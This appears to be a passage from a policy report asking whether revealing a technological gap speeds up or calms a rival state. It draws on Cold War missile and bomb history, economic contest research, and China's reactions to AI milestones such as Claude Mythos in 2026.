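Roger Hilsman, who headed intelligence at the State Department, argued that the American disclosures had pushed Khrushchev into putting missiles in Cuba. While the Americans believed in a Soviet lead, Khrushchev could get some of the benefits of one just by claiming it. Once they stopped believing in it, he needed real missiles within range of the United States, and long-range ones would take years to build. Khrushchev's memoirs partly support this view, since he wrote that the missiles would have evened the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba.

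There are good reasons to doubt that the speech was decisive. Khrushchev said that his main aim was to protect Cuba, which the United States had tried to invade using Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to subvert. American missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border, were becoming operational in the spring of 1962. The decision also came seven months after the speech. Gilpatric himself, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, called the deployment "a very important tactical step" that would complicate American plans for NATO and Berlin, but he did not regard it as a major strategic move.

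Khrushchev would have had a reason to want missiles in Cuba even if Gilpatric had stayed silent, because the real gap was large and growing. The speech probably mattered because it took away the easier option of continuing to bluff. After the crisis forced him to withdraw the missiles, the Soviet Union built up its long-range forces at home, and by 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

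### Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research effort to build defences that could destroy missiles in flight. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Some of his admirers say it won the Cold War by showing Soviet leaders that they could not keep up, which forced them to seek terms.

Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* faults writers on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) for relying almost exclusively on American sources. Podvig used Soviet sources in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. He found that SDI made arms talks harder and that the Soviet response was limited.

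For about two years Soviet planners hardly took the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) into account. They reacted much faster to weapons they could see. On 13 November 1984 the United States tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft for the second time. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, Kontakt, for its MiG-31 fighter. SDI had no comparable weapon to copy, and a commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov judged that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

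The Soviet defence industry wanted a matching programme anyway. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, one on ground-based defences and the other on space weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it, without committing to deploy anything. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The space package even included the Mir space station, probably because the industry expected projects labelled as a response to SDI to get funding more reliably.

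One project in the package was Skif, a satellite meant to carry a laser. The government ordered a first flight in 1986, so early that the engineers could prepare only a mock-up. By the time it was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking an arms agreement, and officials cancelled every experiment that looked like a weapons test. The spacecraft took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

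By then the Soviet Union had found a cheaper way to counter an American defence in space. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Gorbachev's summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, asked for ways to defeat such a defence. The plans it received the next summer included engines that burned for less time, heat-absorbing coatings, missiles that rotated to make them harder for a laser to burn through, and better decoys. Under one scheme, a heavy missile would carry eight small second stages so that it presented eight targets instead of one early in its flight. Most of these measures used proven technology and cost relatively little.

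The Soviet Union never deployed these countermeasures. It kept them for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. Podvig thinks that having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts in their own missiles. In 1987 they stopped making an agreement conditional on limits to SDI. They sought terms after they had decided they could cope with the American programme.

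Podvig's evidence also counts against the idea that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. Most of the Soviet projects never got beyond paper, and the expensive ones had started before SDI. SDI also didn't persuade Soviet leaders that missiles were a waste of money, since they funded new ones designed to get through missile defenses. One project from those years, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere, flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004.

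SDI was a plan, so it proved much less than an explosion or a test score would. A sober assessment of how far the technology was from working helped calm Soviet leaders. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists had worked closely with American scientists on public reports about it. This episode is one of the closest Cold War parallels to a shared evaluation, and it supports the case that facts can reassure. But the internal Soviet assessments also recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry get its programme approved.

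### A race the Soviet Union abandoned

The Soviet Union gave up the race to the moon. Its N1 moon rocket exploded on 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before Americans landed there. Two more launches failed, and the government stopped the project in 1974. Soviet officials denied for two decades that they had been racing, and shifted the country's efforts to space stations, where it was ahead.

Soviet leaders were far behind the United States in the nuclear race in the summer of 1945 and in the moon race in the summer of 1969. They put almost unlimited resources into building a bomb, but quit the moon race within five years. The size of the gap cannot explain the difference. The stakes may explain it, because losing the moon race damaged Soviet prestige, while losing the nuclear race might have ended the Soviet state. But all of these cases come from a single secretive state, whose leaders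 did not have to explain a defeat to voters.

### When to reveal progress in a contest

Economists can compare many contests between people or firms, and sometimes randomly assign what each contestant learns. They usually expect contestants who are behind to become discouraged. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) calls this the "discouragement effect" and gives the example of American presidential primaries, in which the early result in New Hampshire can reduce competition in later states.

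*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, explains why news of a rival's progress can both encourage and discourage a competitor that is behind. In the paper's model, two competitors must complete two stages to win a prize, and neither knows at first whether the first stage is possible. When one completes it, the news encourages the other by proving that the stage is possible, but also discourages it by showing that it has fallen behind.

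Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. Suppose that effort costs $1 million a year, the first stage takes six months on average and the second takes two years. Ignoring interest, a leader working alone will finish the second stage if the prize is at least $2 million. The laggard must spend about $0.5 million to catch up and another $1 million on a final race that it has an even chance of winning. It therefore stays in only if half the prize is at least $1.5 million, which requires a prize of at least $3 million.

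Bimpikis and colleagues also find that openness can discourage competitors when nobody has succeeded yet. Suppose each of two competitors starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, it will take a year on average. After a year of failure, a competitor who knows only its own results lowers that chance to about 27 per cent, while one who knows that both have failed lowers it to about 12 per cent and is more likely to quit. To get the most from the competitors, they therefore suggest a silent period, followed by an announcement of any progress. In their model, this always works better than continuous disclosure if the prize is large enough to keep the laggard in. It also works better than permanent silence if the second stage is long and the first looks unlikely to be possible.

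These economists want as much effort as possible. For governments that would prefer a slower AI race, the same result is a warning.

Serena (2021) concludes from a different model that an organiser who wants the greatest effort from two contestants should reveal their abilities if both are strong and hide them otherwise. This fits the worry that two capable states will both push harder if they learn that the race between them is close.

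### Leaderboards

The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. A public leaderboard shows every team's best score so far. Lemus and Marshall's *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests, which had an average of 894 teams and prizes from $1,000 to $500,000.

Teams were more likely to quit as they fell behind. When the distance to the best score grew by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), the chance that a team's latest entry would be its last rose by 2.8 percentage points. The effect almost disappeared among teams that finished in the top quarter. After somebody beat the best score by a wide margin, the teams that ended up in the top ten sent about 5 per cent more entries, while the rest sent about 4 per cent fewer. Causation may partly run the other way, because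 a team that keeps trying is more likely to finish in the top ten.

All of these contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall used a mathematical model of the teams' decisions to estimate what would have happened without one. Hiding it would have cut the number of entries by about 21 per cent and lowered the best score by 1.7 per cent on average. The stronger teams accounted for the fall. But in about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard made the best score worse.

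An accompanying experiment randomly assigned 220 students to 44 five-person contests, each of which lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card. The half with a leaderboard received about 39 entries on average, compared with about 8 for the others, and the best score was higher by 30 per cent of the average. This is a very large effect, but the contests without a leaderboard gave students no feedback, so some of the extra effort may have come from seeing their own scores rather than anyone else's.

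### How far behind

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied how the size of a lead matters. They had 180 students in Abu Dhabi compete in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams, about $5, with each student bidding twice. The student with the higher total won, but both had to pay what they had bid, much as rivals in a race pay for their research whether or not they win. Between bids, students learned either their rival's exact first bid, whether it had passed a certain level, or only who was ahead.

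The type of feedback made no detectable difference to the two students' combined bids, which were 7 to 9 per cent more than the prize was worth in all the versions. Goel and colleagues did not compare these versions with one that gave no feedback, so the result is better evidence about how much detail to share than about whether to share at all.

A large lead discouraged the student who was behind. The table gives estimates for a student who saw the rival's exact bid and had bid nothing in the first round.

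| Rival's lead, as a share of the prize | Average second bid, as a share of the prize | Chance of dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 18% |
| 20% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 24% | 56% |

The small rise at a 20 per cent lead may be due to chance. The fall at larger leads is clearer, although even then the student who was behind often fought on.

Evidence from sport is just as mixed on narrow gaps. Jonah Berger and Devin Pope reported in 2011 that basketball teams slightly behind at half-time won more often than expected, suggesting that a small deficit spurs people on. According to *Varying reference-point salience* (2025), later researchers could not reproduce this in several other settings. The paper's own study of ski jumping found the reverse. In events with a cutoff at 30, jumpers ranked 29th or 30th beforehand did better in the first round than those ranked 31st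 or 32nd, but only after a rule change made the cutoff obvious.

Reactions also depend on what people believed beforehand. Ghazala Azmat, Nagore Iriberri and two colleagues told some Spanish university students where they ranked, and the students' results got worse for a while. Most had underestimated their rank, so the news was good and they apparently relaxed.

### What carries over to states

A state cannot drop out of a rivalry the way a student can drop out of a contest for a gift card, and its leaders may fear conquest or permanent subordination if they lose. *From Custer to Thermopylae* (Gelder, 2014) models this by adding a penalty for the loser. In the model, the laggard then makes a "last stand" where it would otherwise have given up.

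The two-stage contest shows why. With a prize of $2.5 million, the laggard quits. If losing also costs $0.5 million, the laggard stays in, because quitting makes that loss certain, while catching up brings an even chance of avoiding it. In this example, a dollar of penalty has the same effect as an extra dollar of prize.

Gelder and Kovenock tested how players respond to falling behind in a laboratory contest, reported in *Dynamic Behavior and Player Types in Majoritarian Multi-Battle Contests*. Players most often escalated, which the theory had not predicted. Others made last stands or surrendered, and how often they did each depended on how much it mattered to win or to avoid losing. Governments that fear for their survival are unlikely to be easier to discourage than students playing for small sums.

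A trailing state may also gain something without ever taking the lead. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, modelled a race in which each stage can carry its own prize, and found that even a large lead does not fully discourage the other player. AI works like this, because a company can earn a great deal from the world's second-best model. The discouragement that Lemus and Marshall found among ordinary Kaggle teams is therefore a poor guide to how a large state with capable companies would react. Such a state is more like the teams near the top of the leaderboard, which kept going.

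None of these experiments let a player cut corners in a way that endangered everyone, so they measure effort and provide no direct evidence about safety. A state that works harder after a bad result might hire more researchers, or it might skip tests, as Soviet managers did in the Urals.

The players also had to compete on the organiser's terms, so they could not copy the leader's entry, deny the score or offer to share the prize. The Soviet Union, by contrast, copied the American bomb, tried to make up for its lack of long-range missiles by placing shorter-range ones in Cuba, and planned to overwhelm a space defence with decoys. It responded most calmly to the space defence, which it had found a cheap way to counter. It is uncertain whether a state trailing in AI would have a similar option. Better security might reduce the advantage of a rival that leads in hacking, but it would do little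 about a rival whose models speed up all of its research.

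## How China has reacted to measured inferiority in AI

China provides the closest available evidence of how a state reacts to learning that it trails in AI. Since late 2022, its officials, companies and scholars have repeatedly seen public evidence that American models were better, from product launches, rankings and US government tests. None of it came from an exchange between the two governments. Some responded by speeding up their work, while others competed on different terms, disputed the size of the gap or took an interest in talks. Many did several of these at once.

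### Looser rules after ChatGPT

In the early 2020s, many in the Communist Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, and had perhaps passed it in some areas. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the government felt secure enough to fine its technology companies heavily and tighten control over them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a shock that revealed how far China had fallen behind.

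The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, still proposed strict rules at first. Its April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and of everything their models wrote, which no developer could do. Scholars published suggested changes, and companies lobbied quietly, including Baidu, which had just released a chatbot to a limited group. The final rules in July adopted many of the suggestions, and the government put off a general AI law. An analysis by the scholar Zhang Linghan took its title from the party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

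Opponents of disclosure fear this kind of effect, in which evidence of a gap helps companies win looser rules. But these rules mainly governed what chatbots could tell the public, so relaxing them did not mean skipping tests for dangerous abilities. Concern about such abilities grew in the same period. Senior academics close to the government began to write about humans losing control of AI, and Chinese representatives attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

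ChatGPT was also only one of several shocks. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips that large models need. The restrictions did less damage at first than Chinese leaders feared, because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but nobody knew that yet. Economic growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent the following June. These problems would have given the Chinese government good reason to go easier on its technology companies even if a Chinese company had developed ChatGPT.

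Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in these events, in which Chinese leaders loosen regulation to promote growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If they are right, China might loosen its AI regulation after a shared evaluation that showed it well behind, and tighten it after one that showed it level with its rival. Until 2025, though, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy.

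### DeepSeek's success and Xi's "gap"

China's confidence returned in January 2025, even though its economy stayed weak, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings, and state-owned companies and local governments rushed to use DeepSeek's models.

China also tightened its controls. Provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports. In March regulators adopted rules for labelling AI-generated content. These measures are some evidence for the cycle, which predicts tighter control if confidence matters more than growth. But any state might guard a company that had suddenly become valuable, and screening investors doesn't make a model safer.

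In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China had to "face up to the gap" in AI and redouble its efforts, with priority for high-end chips and basic software. Chinese models were then closer to the frontier than at any time since ChatGPT appeared, so Xi was using the gap to demand more work while it was shrinking. He put no figure on it, and a leader doesn't need an official measurement to make such a demand. At the same session Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and he evidently saw no contradiction between catching up faster and guarding against danger.

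### Alarm over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described in detail how well it could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mostly American companies, through Project Glasswing, so people in China could read about the model's strength but could not use it. One veteran of the Chinese security industry wrote that the industry was still sharpening swords while the other side had just rolled out an automatic Gatling gun.

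ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* also translates some calmer reactions. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. A security researcher using the name Wen'an joked that half the people in his field should jump into a river, but added that the published flaws could not yet be used to empty anyone's Alipay account. He thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

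GeekPark's sister outlet, Founder Park, was more pessimistic, calling the belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up an illusion. It argued that once the leading companies stopped selling their best models, followers could no longer train on those models' answers and would find it harder to learn how they worked. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried more about Glasswing than about the model. They said Glasswing's members would find and repair flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies also use, while Chinese security firms would have to find the same flaws on their own. The analysts expected the gap in security technology to widen.

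The fullest Chinese case for a crash response came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, at a conference in Beijing in June. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. In the speech, which Sina published as *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026), Zhou warned of a second "one-way transparency". During the first, he said, foreign hackers lurked unseen in Chinese networks, and 360 took 20 years to learn to detect them. Now American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems for flaws, while Chinese companies were not even allowed to look at it.

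Zhou's fear is close to the argument that secrecy protects the weaker side, but he thought China had to catch up, and to find and repair its own flaws before somebody else found them. He then presented a system that 360 called a domestic answer to Mythos. It had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent.

Zhou's claims need some caution, because he sells protection against attacks and his alarm also advertised his business. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which carries a notice that it is company publicity, reports that he said 360's system matched Mythos. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that American models were 20 to 30 per cent more capable. Both statements could be true if 360's other software made up for a weaker model, since the system combines AI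 models with human experts' methods and a library of known flaws.

### Who sped up

DeepSeek is the clearest case of acceleration. For three years it had relied on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and taken no outside money. Within a few months of the Mythos announcement it raised $7.4 billion, the largest first fundraising by any Chinese start-up. In The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, three people familiar with Liang's thinking said that Mythos had changed his mind. They may be right, but the cost of training leading models was rising anyway, and DeepSeek would probably have needed investors eventually.

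Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. He was roughly right, at least on hacking. In December UK AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to the model Tang meant.

The Mythos announcement cannot explain all of this progress. In June, security researchers were already saying that a new Z.ai model could match the latest American ones at finding bugs, although it lagged at other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. Z.ai released that model about ten weeks after the announcement, so it had presumably begun most of the work before then. Chinese companies were also competing for customers, so they would have tried to build better models whatever Anthropic announced.

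Exclusion may have alarmed people in China as much as inferiority did. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5, and Zhou opened his speech by discussing the ban. American chip controls had already made many people in China feel that the United States was trying to hold their country down. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* links this feeling to the memory of the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers dominated China. If two governments agreed to share test results, they would at least avoid one source of resentment, because each would learn something from the other. Everything China learned about its position after 2022 was one-sided and public, and usually came with a new restriction. China therefore probably reacted more angrily than it would to an agreed exchange.

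### Competing on other terms

China has also tried to make American leadership in the strongest models matter less, mainly by using AI widely. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials want AI in use across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor. A country whose factories, hospitals and government offices all use good AI may gain more from it than a rival gains from a slightly better model that fewer people use.

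The plan came a month before Mythos, so it was not a reaction to it. In 2024, before DeepSeek's success, the government had already announced its "AI+" campaign for wider use of AI. The campaign may have been partly a response to the gap that ChatGPT exposed, but a government facing weak growth and a shrinking workforce would want such a campaign even if it led the world in AI.

Chinese companies also compete through open-weight models. A company with the second-best model can attract users by giving it away or charging very little, and this has worked well for Chinese companies. By September 2026 they had built five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models. Huang Ping, an academic at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, called the AI race a "knockout game" and argued in July that China should strongly back open models to counter the expensive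 closed ones sold by American companies. He also wanted leading technology companies to take over basic research and training from state universities, whose rigid performance targets he said stifled creativity (Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*).

Reuters reported in July that regulators in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would fit the cycle Singer and Sheehan describe, since China would be tightening control as it drew closer to the frontier. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 later that month, apparently without close official scrutiny, and it published the weights of K3's successor in November. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* finds no sign of a coordinated national strategy behind the open models and argues that the company leaders believe in openness, though they also need to earn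 money.

The third part of this effort is domestic chips, which China is developing more in response to a restriction than to a test result. Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's. At the June conference, Zhou launched a security alliance that shares 360's tools with companies making Chinese substitutes for foreign technology, and several Chinese chip designers joined. The alliance was a response to Mythos, but the drive for substitutes began much earlier.

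### Three per cent or eight months?

Chinese officials do not seem to have replied directly when CAISI reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Chinese media and experts have preferred other figures. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at only "around 3 percent", down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. It took the numbers from Bloomberg Intelligence, a foreign research firm, which presumably made them more persuasive.

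A gap of 3 per cent and a lag of several months can both be correct. Suppose the best American model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and the best Chinese model answers 94. The Chinese model scores about 3 per cent lower but fails twice as often, and its developers might need months to remove the extra failures.

Other measures also leave room to choose how large the gap appears. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* compares CAISI's estimate of eight months with a lead of about 2.7 per cent reported by Stanford University for March 2026. It also cites LMArena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best American model led by 27.7 points, meaning people would prefer its answer about 54 per cent of the time. On expert-level questions it led by 46.3 points, meaning they would prefer its answer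 about 57 per cent of the time, and an ordinary user might not notice either difference.

Chinese experts disagree about the gap. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since fallen to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with foreign ones in basic abilities. IDC's analysts, by contrast, had warned in April of a "generational gap" in security, a narrower field in which Chinese companies could not use the leading model.

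Kimi K3 provoked more argument about theft than about its test results. After Moonshot released it in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry responded by threatening "all necessary measures". Chinese officials made no comparable response to the joint British and American tests, in which Kimi K3 trailed far behind at hacking. Beijing seems to object more to possible American sanctions than to test results showing that a Chinese model is behind.

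### Did Mythos bring Beijing to the talks?

In May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue. Chow reported in July that the model had raised concern in both capitals, but it is doubtful that proof of inferiority led Beijing to agree to talks, because Washington made the first public move. A Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the summit's agenda. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the plan on 7 May, it replied that it had no information.

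A Geopolitechs article by a participant in unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts argues that Mythos mainly changed minds in Washington. If the United States made its companies test such models before release, they would lose time to Chinese rivals unless China did the same. If it kept the models from criminals, they might still get an equivalent from a Chinese company. On this account, the United States asked for talks, though it was ahead, because it expected China to catch up soon.

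Beijing had also been willing to discuss AI long before Mythos. It published proposals for global AI governance in October 2023 and sent a delegation to meet American officials in Geneva in 2024. The Americans complained privately that the delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that it had not seriously engaged with the risks of the most advanced models. Mythos may therefore have had more effect on what Chinese officials wanted from talks than on their willingness to hold them.

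Early on, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to its Mythos model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and they refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The officials were inferring this, and the request could have been the think tank's own idea.

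Official language became more cooperative over the summer. In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's economic planning agency, said China would explore working with other countries to oversee AI. In July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and he also praised openness. Neither man mentioned Mythos in the passages ChinaTalk translated.

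The best evidence that China responded with both alarm and diplomacy is from August. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarises a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon. The officials wanted a "win-win" tone at the coming AI talks, but they were also drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first. The sanctions would have been mostly symbolic, because Anthropic does not operate in China. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that by the end of the month Beijing was publicly rebuking Anthropic while setting terms for the dialogue.

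Mythos probably made talks more urgent for Beijing, but there is no good evidence that Beijing would have refused them otherwise. It was also an unusual kind of bad news, because a model that can break into Chinese power grids gives Chinese officials something specific to discuss with Washington, which a lower score in mathematics would not.

Chinese interest in talks did not extend to joint testing. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts suspected that the United States would use joint evaluations to collect intelligence on China's leading AI companies. They would probably find it unacceptable for a test to give Americans access to a model's weights or code. But without such access, neither side could easily check the other's promises.

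Some Chinese observers also think that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. If a shared evaluation showed a narrow gap, they would see American offers to negotiate as an attempt to hold China back before it caught up, and if it showed a wide gap, they would expect more pressure.

### China and the call to slow down

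American AI executives inadvertently tested Chinese attitudes in the summer of 2026. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Chinese officials did not respond. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal, but argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. He called for tighter chip controls to preserve that lead.

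This time the foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) concludes that Chinese officials were attacking what he had said about China more than the idea of slowing down.

In the mathematical models of a race, a leader that knows it is well ahead takes more care, which lowers the risk for both states. Amodei's plan follows that logic, but the models treat the gap as fixed, whereas he also wanted to keep China from closing it. Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome American caution that depended on holding China back. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China and were anxious about its progress.

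Outside the official press, Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others thought the plan unworkable. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in pacing their development.

Chinese officials who reject a slowdown may still worry about AI, but not always about the same dangers as Americans. The weekend that Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six main risks, including a threat to the political regime's security (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came closer to American fears in November, when it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and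 threaten human survival. It did not call for slower development. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) sets that warning beside the ambitions of Chinese companies at the time, such as Z.ai's aim to make its next model "fully self-training".

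## Whether a confirmed lead emboldens or restrains the leader

Some Chinese observers expect more American pressure when the American lead is large. In the mathematical models, a leader who knows it is well ahead takes more care. A government with a large lead could also relax and let the lead shrink without getting anything in return, press its rival for concessions while the advantage lasts, or keep racing to widen it. If it learns that its lead is small, it might cut safety testing to stay ahead, or offer terms while it still has something to trade.

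### The Manhattan Project after Alsos

The United States began its atomic bomb project mainly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1943 the US Army set up an intelligence mission, called Alsos, to follow Allied troops through Europe and find out how far German physicists had got. After Allied forces took Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. German scientists had not even built a working reactor, which Americans had done in Chicago two years earlier.

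A rival's private papers are better evidence than a test score, because the rival did not write them for the leader to read. The American lead was also very large, but the bomb project did not slow down. In his memoir *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested it on 16 July, in stormy weather that their chief meteorologist had wanted to avoid, because President Truman wanted the result during his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

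Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left because Germany had no bomb. In a 1985 essay he wrote that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one. He left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons. He thought others stayed because they were curious about the science, wanted to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would harm their careers.

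Most of the scientists never had to choose as Rotblat did, because the army told few of them what Alsos had found. The officials who could have stopped the project knew, but they were also fighting Japan, which had no serious bomb project. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The bomb had other uses by the time the German threat disappeared. AI companies would likewise have customers for stronger models even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

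### Four years of monopoly

After the war the United States did relax for a while. It had 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg. Reactor problems and smaller postwar budgets explain much of the slow pace. In June 1946 the United States also offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused. The American monopoly on the bomb gave Washington little power to dictate terms. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while that monopoly still held.

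In September 1949 American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The following month a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the government not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. They argued in part that the United States was strong enough to hold back, because its large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to build one.

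Truman had advice to hold back and a proposal for terms, but in January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The United States tested one in November 1952. News that its lead had shrunk had made the United States speed up, though fear of the Soviet Union after the Berlin blockade also influenced Truman's decision.

### Whether superior states get their way

Two studies in a 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* disagree about whether nuclear strength helps a state get what it wants. Matthew Kroenig thinks a crisis between nuclear powers is a contest in taking risks, and that the state with more warheads can take more risks because it would suffer less in a war. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are poor tools for making demands.

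Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He split them into pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 cases. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their goals in about 54 per cent of cases, and states with fewer did so in about 15 per cent. The advantage remained in regressions that controlled for conventional military strength, how close the crisis was to each state's territory, and whether each could retaliate after a first strike.

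Sechser and Fuhrmann collected 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and other states about 32 per cent. After allowing for differences between the cases, they found no reliable effect of nuclear weapons on success. In a 2017 book they found that having the larger arsenal also gave little advantage.

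Both could be right, because they count different things. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it keeps what it has when a rival demands it. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only threats meant to make the other side give something up or change course. Superiority may help a state resist a rival's demands without helping it win concessions.

Kroenig's 52 cases are also only 26 pairs, and several pairs can come from one crisis, so they provide less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would. Participants in the same crisis have also disagreed about the effect of nuclear superiority. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defence Secretary McNamara that the United States had the strategic advantage and that this was no time to run scared. Twenty years later, McNamara, Gilpatric and four other former officials wrote that the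 crisis had shown how little that superiority mattered.

Neither study measured what leaders knew about the gap, so they are weak evidence about the effect of confirming one. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for their result may also make it less reassuring about AI. They argue that a threat works best when the state making it can seize what it wants or can carry out the threat with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons help with neither. Using an AI to shut down a rival's power grid would harm the attacker much less than using a nuclear weapon would, so a confirmed lead in hacking might be more useful for coercion than a larger nuclear arsenal was.

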